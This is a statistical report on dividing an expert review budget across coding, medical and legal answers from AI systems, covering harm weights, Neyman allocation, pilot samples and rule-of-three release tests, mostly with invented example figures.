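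A bigger problem is that the calculation counts only lawsuit payouts, which makes it a rough estimate of the defendant's legal exposure and a poor measure of harm to patients. About 1,499 of every 1,500 errors don't lead to a lawsuit, and the calculation treats them as costing nothing. Some of those patients may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong, and others may spend months on the wrong treatment without suing. The estimate also leaves out legal fees, lost customers and the work of correcting the error. It may be too high in one respect. If the average payout covers only successful claims, including the failed ones would lower it.

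The choice between $333 and $1,000 would change where medicine ranks by expected harm at the invented company. Suppose an average coding error costs $10 of a developer's time and an average medical error costs the same as a diagnostic one. At $333, medicine's harm weight would be about 33 and its expected harm about 13,300 units, just above coding's 12,000. At $1,000, the weight would be 100 and the expected harm about 40,000 units, well above law's 30,000.

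### Comparing pairs of cases

Experts can also compare harms directly. A panel might choose between preventing one medical error that causes a week in hospital and preventing a number of coding errors that each take an hour to fix. The organiser raises or lowers the number of coding errors until the panel finds the choice difficult. If that happens at 200, the medical error weighs 200 times as much as one coding error. Health economists use a similar method, called the person trade-off, to compare treatments. Asking only which error is worse would produce a ranking, with the same limits as any other ranking.

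Few experts know more than one domain, so the descriptions should give the consequences in plain terms, such as days in hospital, income lost or hours of repair. Non-specialists can then join the panel too. The organiser should also check that the panel's answers are consistent. If the panel judges a medical error to be as bad as 50 coding errors and a legal error as bad as 10, it should judge a medical error to be as bad as 5 legal errors. If it says 20 when asked directly, it has not yet settled on a scale.

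Answers can depend on how the organiser asks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students to score image captions, each with one planted error. The students rated errors about a person's gender most severe, followed by errors about clothing colour, age and clothing type. An earlier study had found the order colour, gender, clothing type and age. Sun and colleagues suggest the results may differ because their participants worked in a laboratory instead of online and did not see a correct caption next to the image. If the order of four simple errors can change like this, a company should expect its harm weights to change somewhat too, and should probably ask the same question in more than one way.

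Asking a language model instead would not solve the problem. Of the four models Sun and colleagues tested, only ByteDance's Doubao ranked the errors in the same order as the students. Most of the others treated colour errors as much milder than people did.

### Shared classes with an exchange rate

A company can also define a few severity classes that apply to every domain and agree on how many errors in one class equal one error in the next. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists, as a weakness of risk matrices, the lack of a rule for how many low risks equal a medium one. In their own analysis, they gave five severity classes the values 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

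Such values can produce surprising rankings. Cytomegalovirus, a common infection in the low severity class, was present in 40% of blood donors and had a severity of 100, for a risk of 40. HIV was present in one donor in a million and had a severity of 100,000, for a risk of 0.1. The cytomegalovirus risk is 400 times as large, but this assumes that 1,000 cytomegalovirus infections are as bad as one case of HIV, an assumption that an exchange rate at least makes explicit.

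For the invented company, the classes might look like this.

| Class (invented) | Medicine | Coding | Law | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms | Badly named variable | Wrong subsection for a correct rule | 0 |
| Minor | An extra check-up | A short repair | An hour of a lawyer's time | 1 |
| Moderate | An extra procedure | A day without service | A lost deposit | 10 |
| Severe | Lasting disability | Private records exposed | A lost home | 100 |
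| Extreme | Death | A fatal equipment failure | Years of wrongful imprisonment | 1,000 |

Suppose that, of 100 wrong medical answers, 5 could do no harm, 40 minor harm, 46 moderate, 5 severe and 4 extreme. Their weights add up to 5,000, which gives the average of 50 the company has used so far. The four extreme errors account for 80% of the total. If the company gave extreme harm a weight of 500 instead of 1,000, medicine's average weight would fall to 30, and at 2,000 it would rise to 90.

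Weighted classes are probably the most practical of the three methods. Reviewers only have to choose a class, which they can do within their own field, and the company can change the weights later without paying for the reviews again. The company still has to decide how to set the weights, and paired comparisons and monetary costs are both useful for that. For example, a legal error that costs a client $2,000 is easy to place between two other errors with known costs.

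### Disagreement between raters

Even trained reviewers often put the same error in different classes. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, two clinicians independently rated 114 of the 259 harmful suggestions and agreed on 78.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.716. It rose to 0.881 under a version that penalises near misses less, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring classes. In the study by Curran and colleagues, two lawyers had a kappa of 0.66 on the summaries they both labelled.

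Lopez and colleagues settled each disagreement by taking the more severe label. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing dangerous advice, but it raises the average severity. If one rater chooses a class with a weight of 1 and the other a class with a weight of 10, the rule records 10, whereas averaging the two weights would give 5.5. The other 145 suggestions had only one rater, so the rule could not raise their labels. If the invented company had two reviewers for each medical error and one for each coding error, this rule would make medicine look more harmful simply because more people had read its answers.

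NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three physicians agree, which lowers the rate of severe errors it reports. Suppose each of three independent raters has a 50% chance of calling an error severe. The error would be counted as severe 12.5% of the time under NOHARM's rule, but 87.5% of the time if one vote were enough. Two medical studies with different voting rules could therefore report very different rates of severe error for the same answers.

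To allocate a budget, a company should keep every label, check with the raters that any large disagreement isn't a mistake, and then average the weights. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), a method for scoring social harm in models' answers, instead uses a formula that gives a result between the average and the highest rating. With the paper's settings, scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 from three judges combine to about 0.69, compared with an average of 0.37. This keeps a single high score from being averaged away, but it still favours the more severe view, so a company that uses the formula should apply it in every domain, with the same number of raters in each.

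### Averages and rare disasters

Expected harm counts rare disasters, as the four extreme errors in the medical example show, but a sample may easily miss them. At a 4% error rate, with 4% of errors extreme, 100 random medical reviews have only about a 15% chance of including an extreme error. The other errors have an average weight of about 10, so a company that relied on a typical sample would set medicine's weight at a fifth of its true value. It would do better to separately estimate how often extreme errors occur, with help from incident reports and complaints.

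The main measure in *SHARP* is conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average score of the worst 5% of answers. For the invented company, at a flat 50 units per medical error, the worst 5 of 100 typical medical answers are the 4 wrong ones and a harmless one, so CVaR is 40, compared with 10 for law and 1 for coding. Medical answers do twice as much harm as legal ones on average, but four times as much by CVaR.

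Abhishek and colleagues applied their method to 11 models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. They argue that models with a similar average can differ more than twofold in their worst answers. But in their main results, ranking the models by average and by CVaR gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. The scores come from three language models and were not checked against human ratings. The results are therefore weak evidence that a tail measure would change a company's priorities.

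CVaR also has drawbacks for allocation. It ignores volume, as a split by severity alone does, and it needs a large sample, since the worst 5% of 100 reviews is only five answers. A company can reasonably report CVaR next to expected harm as a warning, but should not replace expected harm with it.

### Different victims and reversible harms

Adding up weighted harms also treats them as if one person bore them all. If a medical error has 50 times the weight of a small coding error, preventing 51 coding errors counts as better than preventing one medical error, even though developers bear the first harm and a patient bears the second. Some people would reject that trade however much weight the medical error had. A company that agrees with them can first set a minimum level of protection for patients, then use the weights only for the rest of the budget. Pricing harms by the company's own losses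 makes the problem worse, because a patient's injury then counts only if it costs the company money.

A single average weight for a domain can also hide differences between groups within it. The late-2024 models that Curran and colleagues tested produced major hallucinations in 24% of responses about Los Angeles and 46% of responses about Sydney.

Another objection is that some harms can be undone. A developer can often reverse a faulty change within minutes, while a client who misses a filing deadline may lose a claim for good. The WHO classes partly allow for this, because they ask about lasting harm. For other domains, a company can calculate the weight as follows:

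Harm weight = chance of correction in time × harm if corrected + chance of no correction × full harm

If people correct 80% of legal errors in time, and those errors do 2.5 units of harm each while the rest do 40 each, the average weight of a legal error is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 10.

Krisper is wary of lowering a risk score on the grounds that somebody might detect the problem. In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies ranks, a better detection rating can greatly lower the score even though the hazard is just as severe. The formula above avoids multiplying ranks by using probabilities, but the warning still applies because detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The chance of correction should therefore be estimated from records of past errors.

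### Who sets the weights

The people who choose the weights largely decide which domain looks most harmful. *SHARP* describes its weights as value judgements that others may change. For example, its bias score gives 65% of the weight to the intensity of the bias and 35% to the number of groups affected, and the paper doesn't claim that this split is the correct one. Its method also converts ratings from 1 to 10 into scores from 0 to 1 by assuming that all the steps are equal, which is another, less obvious value judgement.

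A company that counts errors without setting weights still gives each one a weight of 1, and so treats a fatal dose and a misnamed variable as equally bad. It is better to choose the weights publicly, to include people who bear the harms in the decision, and then to test how much the results depend on the weights. Patients and clients see an error differently from the company that pays for it, and doctors may have an interest in a high weight for medicine.

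Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating an analysis at different prices and find that the best model for a task often stays the same across a wide range of them. Only the ratios between harm weights affect the comparison, so the invented company can keep coding's weight at 1 and vary the other two. The table shows which domain has the most expected harm when the company halves or doubles each of those weights.

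| | Law at 5 | Law at 10 | Law at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine at 25 | Law | Law | Law |
| Medicine at 50 | Medicine | Law | Law |
| Medicine at 100 | Medicine | Medicine | Law |

Coding never ranks first, so the company can conclude that coding isn't its most harmful domain without settling the argument about weights. The order of medicine and law depends on the weights, so the company should spend its time with the panel comparing those two. How many reviewers to move when a weight changes depends on what the reviews are for.

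## Dividing a budget to measure harm across domains

If the company wants to measure total harm, the best split of the budget gives the most precise estimate of that total. Survey statisticians solved this problem. The basic rule, Neyman allocation, comes from a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, and William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977) is a standard reference for the version that accounts for costs.

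### Deriving the split

Suppose a domain has N answers, of which a share p are wrong, and each error does h units of harm. Reviewers read n randomly chosen answers at c dollars each. To estimate the domain's harm, the company multiplies the share of reviewed answers that they find wrong by N and h. It then adds up the estimates for all domains. Because the company scales each domain's result by its number of answers, the total is right on average however the reviews are divided. The split only affects how far any single estimate is likely to be from the true total.

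An answer is either wrong or right, so the variance of one verdict is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average of n verdicts is p(1 − p) ÷ n. Multiplying an estimate by N × h multiplies its variance by the square of N × h:

Variance of a domain's estimated harm = N² × h² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

The variance of the total is the sum of these. To make the sum as small as possible, the company can ask what one more dollar would achieve in each domain. One more review lowers the domain's variance by about N² × h² × p(1 − p) ÷ n², and dividing that by c gives the reduction per dollar. If a dollar achieves more in medicine than in coding, the company should move it to medicine. It can stop when the reduction per dollar is the same everywhere, which happens when n² is proportional to N² × h² × p(1 − p) ÷ c. Taking the square root gives the allocation, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

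Reviews in a domain ∝ N × h × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √c

SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a sampling program, has the same formula with S, the standard deviation within a stratum, in place of h × √(p(1 − p)). *Chapter 3 Stratification*, an online chapter on survey sampling, solves it for a fixed budget:

Reviews in a domain = budget × (N × S ÷ √c) ÷ (sum of N × S × √c over all domains)

The term √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of a single verdict. It is largest when half the answers are wrong and zero when all or none of them are, because one review would then be enough to learn the domain's error rate. The formula uses the square root of the cost because the company learns much more from the first reviews in a domain than from later ones. It should therefore keep buying some reviews even where they are expensive. If the price of a legal review quadrupled, the company should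 halve its legal reviews relative to those in other domains.

The derivation assumes that reviewers always judge correctly, which the report discusses later, and that each domain's sample is a small part of its answers. If the formula assigns a domain more reviews than it has answers, the company should review all of that domain's answers and divide the remaining money among the other domains.

### The split for the invented company

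With the invented figures, the calculation runs as follows.

| Domain (invented) | S | N × S | N × S ÷ √c | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.4 | 24,000 | 3,795 | 196 | $7,800 |
| Medicine | 9.8 | 98,000 | 9,798 | 506 | $50,600 |
| Law | 3.0 | 90,000 | 10,062 | 520 | $41,600 |

Coding produces 78% of the wrong answers but gets 8% of the money. Medicine gets half the money because a few very bad answers make its harm harder to estimate, even though law has more expected harm. At this split, an extra dollar lowers the variance of the harm estimate by about the same amount in each domain. If the company divided its money in proportion to traffic, buying 1,500 coding reviews and 100 medical ones, an extra dollar spent on medicine would lower the variance 1,500 times as much as one spent on coding.

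The standard error of the total is about 6,100 units, so a 95% interval around the true total of 62,000 would run from about 50,000 to 74,000. The next table compares this split with the simpler ones.

| Split (invented) | Coding | Medicine | Law | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-aware Neyman | 196 | 506 | 520 | Lowest |
| Equal number of reviews | 455 | 455 | 455 | 7% higher |
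| Money by expected harm | 484 | 323 | 605 | 18% higher |
| Money by severity | 41 | 820 | 205 | 74% higher |
| Number of reviews by traffic | 1,034 | 172 | 517 | 92% higher |
| Money by error rate | 1,471 | 118 | 368 | 177% higher |
| Money by traffic | 1,500 | 100 | 375 | 215% higher |

An equal number of reviews in each domain does almost as well as the best split, and requires no error rates or harm weights. This is partly because medicine and law happen to need similar numbers of reviews. In general, the variance changes slowly near the best split, so a company whose error rates and harm weights are roughly right will get a variance only slightly above the minimum.

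Splitting the budget in proportion to traffic may carry a larger penalty than a survey statistician would expect, because harm weights make the standard deviation of a medical answer about 25 times that of a coding answer. *Chapter 3 Stratification* describes the gain from Neyman allocation over a proportional split as fairly small, which is true when the strata have similar standard deviations.

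The same chapter warns that the best split for one quantity may be far from the best for another. If the invented company wanted to count wrong answers instead of weighing their harm, it would set every harm weight to 1 and buy about 1,507 coding reviews, 78 medical and 399 legal. The company therefore has to decide which total it wants before hiring reviewers.

The best split depends heavily on the harm weights. If the company cuts medicine's weight from 50 to 10, the best split becomes about 329 coding reviews, 170 medical and 873 legal. The variance of its total will be 80% higher than necessary if it uses 10 when the true weight is 50, and 45% higher if it uses 50 when the true weight is 10. When the panel can't agree on a weight, the higher one is probably the safer choice in this example.

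The short formula also assigns the same harm to every error in a domain. In the earlier example with severity classes, the average medical weight is still 50, but the few extreme errors raise the standard deviation of harm per medical answer from 9.8 to about 40. If nothing changes in the other two domains, medicine should get about 808 reviews instead of 506. A company that records severity should therefore calculate S from the harm of each answer, counting right answers as zero, rather than from the error rate alone. It could also put high-risk medical questions, such as those about drug doses, in a separate stratum so that reviewers read more of the answers where extreme errors are likely.

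Even the best split may not show which domain has the most harm. In the original example, harm in law is 10,000 units higher than in medicine, but the 95% interval for that difference extends about 11,800 units on either side. After a month of reviews, the company would have a usable estimate of total harm but still could not be confident that law had the most.

### When one domain is poorly measured

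The formula minimises the error in the total, regardless of how precisely each domain is measured. With 196 coding reviews, the 95% interval for coding's 20% error rate runs from about 14% to 26%, which is too wide to be of much use to a coding team checking whether last month's changes helped. With medicine's weight cut to 10, its 170 reviews are too few to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 7%.

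Small domains get worse estimates. Suppose the company adds a tax service with 500 answers a month and the same error rate, harm weight and price as law. The formula gives it about nine reviews, and there is a 39% chance that none of the reviewed answers contains an error. Official statisticians face this problem in surveys that must describe both a whole country and each of its regions. Molefe (2022) reviews several attempts to find the best design for such surveys and reports that all of them could give the smallest areas no sample. Simpler designs that gave every area some sample came close to the best result.

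A minimum count is the easiest remedy. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* describes two units per area as a natural lower limit, presumably because calculating a sample variance requires at least two. Two is far too few for rare errors, since two medical reviews have only an 8% chance of including a wrong answer. If the invented company sets a minimum of 300 reviews per domain, coding goes from 196 reviews to 300, and the formula divides the remaining money between medicine and law. The variance of the total rises by only about 2%.

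The company can also aim for equal precision in every domain, with the margin of error measured either in percentage points or relative to the error rate, p. Equal margins in percentage points require reviews in proportion to p(1 − p), which assigns most reviews to coding and leaves medicine with a margin of 2.6 points around a rate of 4%. Equal relative margins require reviews in proportion to (1 − p) ÷ p, which gives more reviews to domains where errors are rare. Relative margins seem more useful here because the difference between 2% and 4% matters more than the difference between 20% and 22%.

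Power allocation, which Bankier proposed in 1988, lies between these aims. In the form that Molefe describes, each stratum gets a sample in proportion to its population raised to some power. A power of 1 gives a proportional split, a power of 0 gives an equal one, and anything in between favours small strata without ignoring size. Molefe reports that it performs particularly well. For harm, the company can use expected harm as the measure of size and also allow for variance and cost:

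Reviews in a domain ∝ (expected harm)^q × √((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ √c

When q is 1, this is the cost-aware Neyman formula in another form. Setting q to ½ gives the tax service about 55 reviews instead of nine and raises the variance of the total by about 5%. The table shows how each remedy would affect the three original domains. Margins are in percentage points around each error rate, at 95% confidence.

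| Remedy (invented) | Reviews: coding, medicine, law | Margins: coding, medicine, law | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196, 506, 520 | 5.7, 1.7, 2.6 | Lowest |
| Minimum of 300 | 300, 483, 496 | 4.6, 1.8, 2.7 | 2% higher |
| Power of ½ | 267, 535, 448 | 4.9, 1.7, 2.8 | 2% higher |
| Equal relative margins | 122, 732, 274 | 7.2, 1.4, 3.6 | 26% higher |
| Equal margins in points | 917, 220, 516 | 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 | 60% higher |

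Setting a minimum count per domain and using power allocation with an exponent of ½ both reduce precision so little that a company should nearly always use one of them. The minimum is easier to explain to a domain team, while power allocation adapts better to dozens of domains of very different sizes.

A more formal method is to weight each estimate by its importance and minimise the combined error. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, build on a criterion that adds the weighted errors of the area estimates to the error of the overall estimate. Each area's weight is its population raised to a power between 0 and 2. The designer must choose this power, which determines how much small areas count. Molefe and Clark conclude that the resulting splits do better on this criterion than both equal and proportional splits, which is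 expected because they are chosen to minimise it.

### How existing evaluations divide their experts

The best-known evaluations across several professions mostly use the same number of tasks for each profession. *GDPval* does this in its full set and in the 220-task subset that OpenAI released, which has five tasks per occupation. OpenAI used economic weight to choose the occupations, but not to set the number of tasks for each. It took the sectors that contribute more than 5% of US output, then the five largest mainly digital occupations in each sector by total pay.

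For its main results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each result, or 1,980 gradings per model. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. At that rate, grading one model's results would cost about $170,000, although experts probably work faster on a task they have already seen. Each occupation's 45 gradings per model cover only five tasks, the same weakness as in NOHARM's reworded cases.

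An equal split can miss where the most severe failures occur. OpenAI asked further experts to rate cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional. They rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A company dividing its reviewers by harm would most want to know which occupations have more catastrophic failures, but *GDPval* has too few tasks per occupation (five) to tell. OpenAI also acknowledges that its estimates of the time and money that models save leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

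*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) doubled its test set from 50 to 100 cases for each of four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care doctor. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, and a model passes a task only if it meets every item on an expert's checklist. An automated judge does the grading, so the experts spent their time writing and checking the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks to *GDPval*'s and covers 36 more occupations, an average of at most 2.3 tasks per new occupation. The paper states that the sample is not weighted by economic output.

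None of these benchmarks is designed to add up harm across occupations. A company that wants such a total can still use equal samples if it multiplies each domain's result by that domain's volume and harm weight. But the loss of precision may be much larger than the 7% in the invented example. If costs are equal and nearly all the uncertainty about harm comes from one of 44 domains, an equal split gives that domain only 1/44 of the reviews, and the variance is almost 44 times the minimum possible.

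### Pilots and unknown error rates

The formula needs error rates, which the reviews are meant to estimate. The usual solution is to review in two steps. Reviewers first read a small pilot sample in every domain. The company uses the pilot to estimate each error rate, calculates the best split and spends the remaining money so that the two steps together reach that split. If the invented company begins with 50 reviews per domain, the pilot costs $11,000. If the estimates are accurate, the company would then buy about 146 more coding reviews, 456 more medical reviews and 470 more legal reviews.

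A pilot of 50 medical reviews, however, has a 13% chance of finding no errors, and a pilot of 20 has a 44% chance. If the pilot finds none, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula allocates no further reviews to medicine, even though medical errors do the most harm.

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studied the effect of such errors in experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. The arithmetic is the same for two domains that matter equally and cost the same to review. With a pilot of 20 people in total and normally distributed outcomes, the estimated Neyman split did worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, that range narrowed to between 0.81 and 1.23. For a more skewed distribution, the ranges were 0.49 to 2.22 and 0.64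 to 1.61.

With two groups, even a perfect Neyman split can at most halve the variance of an equal split, while a split based on a bad estimate can increase it without limit. Typical losses are much smaller. In simulations where the two groups had the same standard deviation and the pilot had 20 people, the estimated split raised the squared error by 2.9% for normal outcomes and by 17% to 26% for skewed ones. With a pilot of 50, the increases ranged from 1.5% to 13%.

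Rare, very large values cause the most trouble. Cai and Rafi reanalysed an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered some clients a special savings account. After a year, changes in savings varied about three times as much among these clients as among those who only heard a talk about saving, so Neyman allocation looked promising. But a few clients' savings changed enormously, and the experiment would have needed a pilot of about 475 people before the estimated split beat an equal one.

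Medical harm has a similar distribution. Kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from extreme values, is 3 for a normal distribution. For the invented company, it is 3.25 in coding and 23 in medicine, even if every medical error does the same harm. The medical figure would be higher if errors were divided into severity classes.

However, these results are probably too pessimistic for a split by harm. Cai and Rafi assume that the designer knows nothing about the two groups before the pilot. The invented company already knows its volumes and prices and has agreed on its harm weights, so it only needs the pilot to estimate the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which changes slowly with the error rate p. Raising the error rate from 1% to 4% only about doubles the standard deviation. An estimate of zero is a bigger danger, but a company can easily avoid it.

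One way to avoid an estimated error rate of zero is to add an imaginary error and an imaginary correct answer to every domain's pilot. A medical pilot with no errors in 50 reviews then counts as having 1 error in 52, or 1.9%. If the other estimates are accurate, medicine gets about 418 reviews instead of 506, and the variance of the total is only about 3% higher than the minimum. Cai and Rafi use a cruder rule and split the budget equally whenever either group's estimated variance is zero.

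They also tested ways to move an estimated split partway towards an equal one. The most promising was to raise the ratio of the estimated standard deviations to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, for example, a domain whose estimated standard deviation is four times another's is treated as if it were only twice the other's. The invented company could apply such a power to its estimates of √(p(1 − p)) without changing the volumes or harm weights.

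The company can count the pilot reviews in its final estimate, but a simple average of all reviews will tend to be slightly too low. When the pilot happens to find few errors in a domain, the formula gives that domain fewer further reviews, so the pilot's low error rate gets more weight in the average. The company can remove this bias by fixing the pilot's weight in the final estimate in advance. It also needs to draw the pilot at random from current answers, not from complaints.

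### Using a cheaper model to plan the split

A pilot uses up expert time, so researchers have looked for a free substitute. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate the standard deviations from the behaviour of a smaller, cheaper model. Their method, sometimes described as proxy-Neyman allocation, has four steps:

- The small model answers every question ten times. A program groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups.
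- Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum. The program divides the others into four strata of equal size, from the least disagreement to the most.
- For each stratum, the program calculates the average share of answers that match the most common one. It uses this share as p in √(p(1 − p)), adds 0.75, multiplies by the size of the stratum and allocates expert labels in proportion, with at least one per stratum.
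- Experts label a random sample in each stratum, and the results count in proportion to the stratum's size.

The small model is used only to choose what the experts review. If its predictions are poor, the estimate becomes less precise but remains right on average. This is a major advantage over using the small model's predictions as the final judgments.

Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average) than simple random sampling to reach the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 chosen by simple random sampling. With 70 labels, the squared error fell by up to 28%.

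Most of this gain doesn't require the full method. On one benchmark, Liu, Liu and colleagues kept the same strata and compared several ways to divide the labels among them. The table shows each one's average squared error as a percentage of the error under simple random sampling.

| Division of labels among strata | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of size | 86.3% |
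| Proxy-Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The square-root rule, a simple power allocation, achieved about two thirds of the improvement over a proportional split without using the small model's estimate of the variance. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since with 100 labels proxy-Neyman beat the split based on the true standard deviations, which should be the best possible.

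The offset of 0.75 also keeps the labeling rates fairly even across strata. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, the multiplier lies between 0.75 and 1.25, so no stratum can get labels at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, apart from rounding and the minimum of one. This protects against a small model that is confidently wrong, but it also limits the gain. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, warn that choosing labels by a model's uncertainty can be brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy.

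The tests cover only questions whose answers a program can reduce to a standard form, such as a multiple-choice option. Liu, Liu and colleagues name open-ended answers as an unsolved problem, and most medical and legal advice is open-ended. They also give all errors equal weight. For now, the method looks most useful for forming strata within a domain, where harm weights and prices are similar. A company would still need a pilot to divide money between domains, because a small model's disagreement with itself doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Scores from an automated judge, discussed later, could form the strata instead.

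### After the model changes

A new model can change error rates more in one domain than in another. In Finley and colleagues' tests, the pass rate from xAI's Grok 4.6 to its successor, Grok 4.7, tripled in healthcare, from 2.8% to 8.4% of attempts, but rose only from 12.8% to 14.5% in finance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better in finance (11.3%) than in healthcare (8.4%), but Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better in healthcare (24.7%) than in finance (23.9%). With only 50 healthcare tasks and an automated judge, small differences are weak evidence, but the larger increases are hard to attribute to noise.

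A better model may need more reviews. If a model fails more than half its tasks, improvement moves its failure rate towards 50%, where verdicts vary most. From Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7, the standard deviation of the verdicts, √(p(1 − p)), rose by about 68% in healthcare and 5% in finance. A company that used the Neyman formula to divide reviews between two such domains would have to raise the ratio of healthcare to finance reviews by about 60%. Most services have much lower error rates than the models had on these demanding tasks, so they usually need fewer reviews as their models improve.

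When the model changes, old estimates of harm become unusable immediately, but the old split of reviews across domains may still be good enough. Suppose an upgrade halves the invented company's medical error rate to 2%. If the company keeps using the old estimate, it will report 20,000 units of medical harm a month instead of the true 10,000. But if it takes a new sample with the old split, the variance of its estimated total harm will be only about 3% higher than with the best new split. The company should therefore stop mixing old reviews with new ones immediately, but it can move reviewers later.

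The old split becomes a problem when the error rate changes several-fold in one domain but not in the others. For example, the rate of false citations described earlier was more than five times as high with GPT-5.1 as with GPT-4o. A change that large would more than double the standard deviation in law, and so the number of legal reviews relative to those in other domains. The company can't know in advance which domain will change, so it should run a new pilot in all of them after each upgrade. It should do the same after a change to the model's instructions, its search tools or the people who use it, because any of these can alter the error rate even if the model stays the same.

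## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release in a domain

After an upgrade, the company also has to decide whether to release the new model in each domain. For this it needs evidence that severe errors are rarer than some limit, not a precise estimate of total harm. The lower the limit, the more reviews the company must buy.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the release decision as a hypothesis test. The company assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and it releases the system only if review results this good would be very unlikely under that assumption. Most tests cap the chance of releasing an unsafe system at 5%, but the chance of withholding a safe one can be far higher.

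### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of answers contain a severe error. The chance that n random answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If reviewers find none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

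This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

To plan a test, the company solves the exact equation for n:

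Reviews needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − limit)

The invented company sets limits of 5% for coding, 1% for law and 0.5% for medicine. If reviewers find no severe errors, its requirements are as follows.

| Domain (invented) | Limit | Reviews | Cost | Severe errors a month at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5% | 59 | $2,360 | 3,000 |
| Law | 1% | 299 | $23,920 | 300 |
| Medicine | 0.5% | 598 | $59,800 | 50 |

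The three tests cost $86,080, and medicine accounts for 69% of that with a tenth of the traffic. Volume doesn't appear in the formula, so a medical service with ten million answers a month would need the same 598 reviews. But the same limit per answer allows a larger number of severe errors in a busier service, so the company should consider volume and harm weights when it sets the limits.

The bound covers only the population that reviewers sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If 60 of the 598 medical answers concern children, the upper bound for children is 5%, ten times the limit.

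The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every severe error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If medical reviewers miss one severe error in five, the company needs about 748 clean reviews instead of 598. Conversely, if reviewers wrongly call one acceptable answer in 1,000 severe, a system that makes no severe errors has a 45% chance of failing over 598 reviews. A second reviewer should therefore confirm each severe error before it counts.

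### Safe systems that fail the test

In the earlier example with severity classes, 9 of every 100 wrong medical answers were severe or extreme. At a 4% error rate, 0.36% of all medical answers contain such an error, which is below the limit of 0.5%. Yet the system has only about a 12% chance of passing, because reviewers must find no such errors in 598 reviews. If an upgrade cut the rate of these errors to 0.2%, the system would pass only about 30% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the rate would need to be about one in 11,700 answers.

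Passing a system only if it makes no severe errors in the test requires reading the fewest answers to show that its severe error rate is below a given limit, but it rejects most systems that are only moderately better than the limit. The company can instead allow a few severe errors and read more answers. Under each of the plans below, a medical system with a severe error rate at the 0.5% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

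| Severe errors allowed | Reviews | Cost | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | $59,800 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | $94,700 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | $125,800 | 54% | 87% |
| 3 | 1,549 | $154,900 | 63% | 93% |

To give a system with a true severe-error rate of 0.2% an 80% chance of passing, the company would have to allow up to six severe errors in about 2,370 reviews, which would cost $237,000. Its budget is $100,000 a month, so it has to save up for a longer test, accept a higher limit or expect to withhold some safe systems.

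The company must choose the number of reviews and the number of severe errors allowed before the reviews begin. Suppose it plans 598 reviews with no severe errors allowed, finds one, and then extends the test to 947 reviews with one allowed. A system at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Repeated tests cause the same problem. If the company tests five successive versions that are all at the limit, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes.

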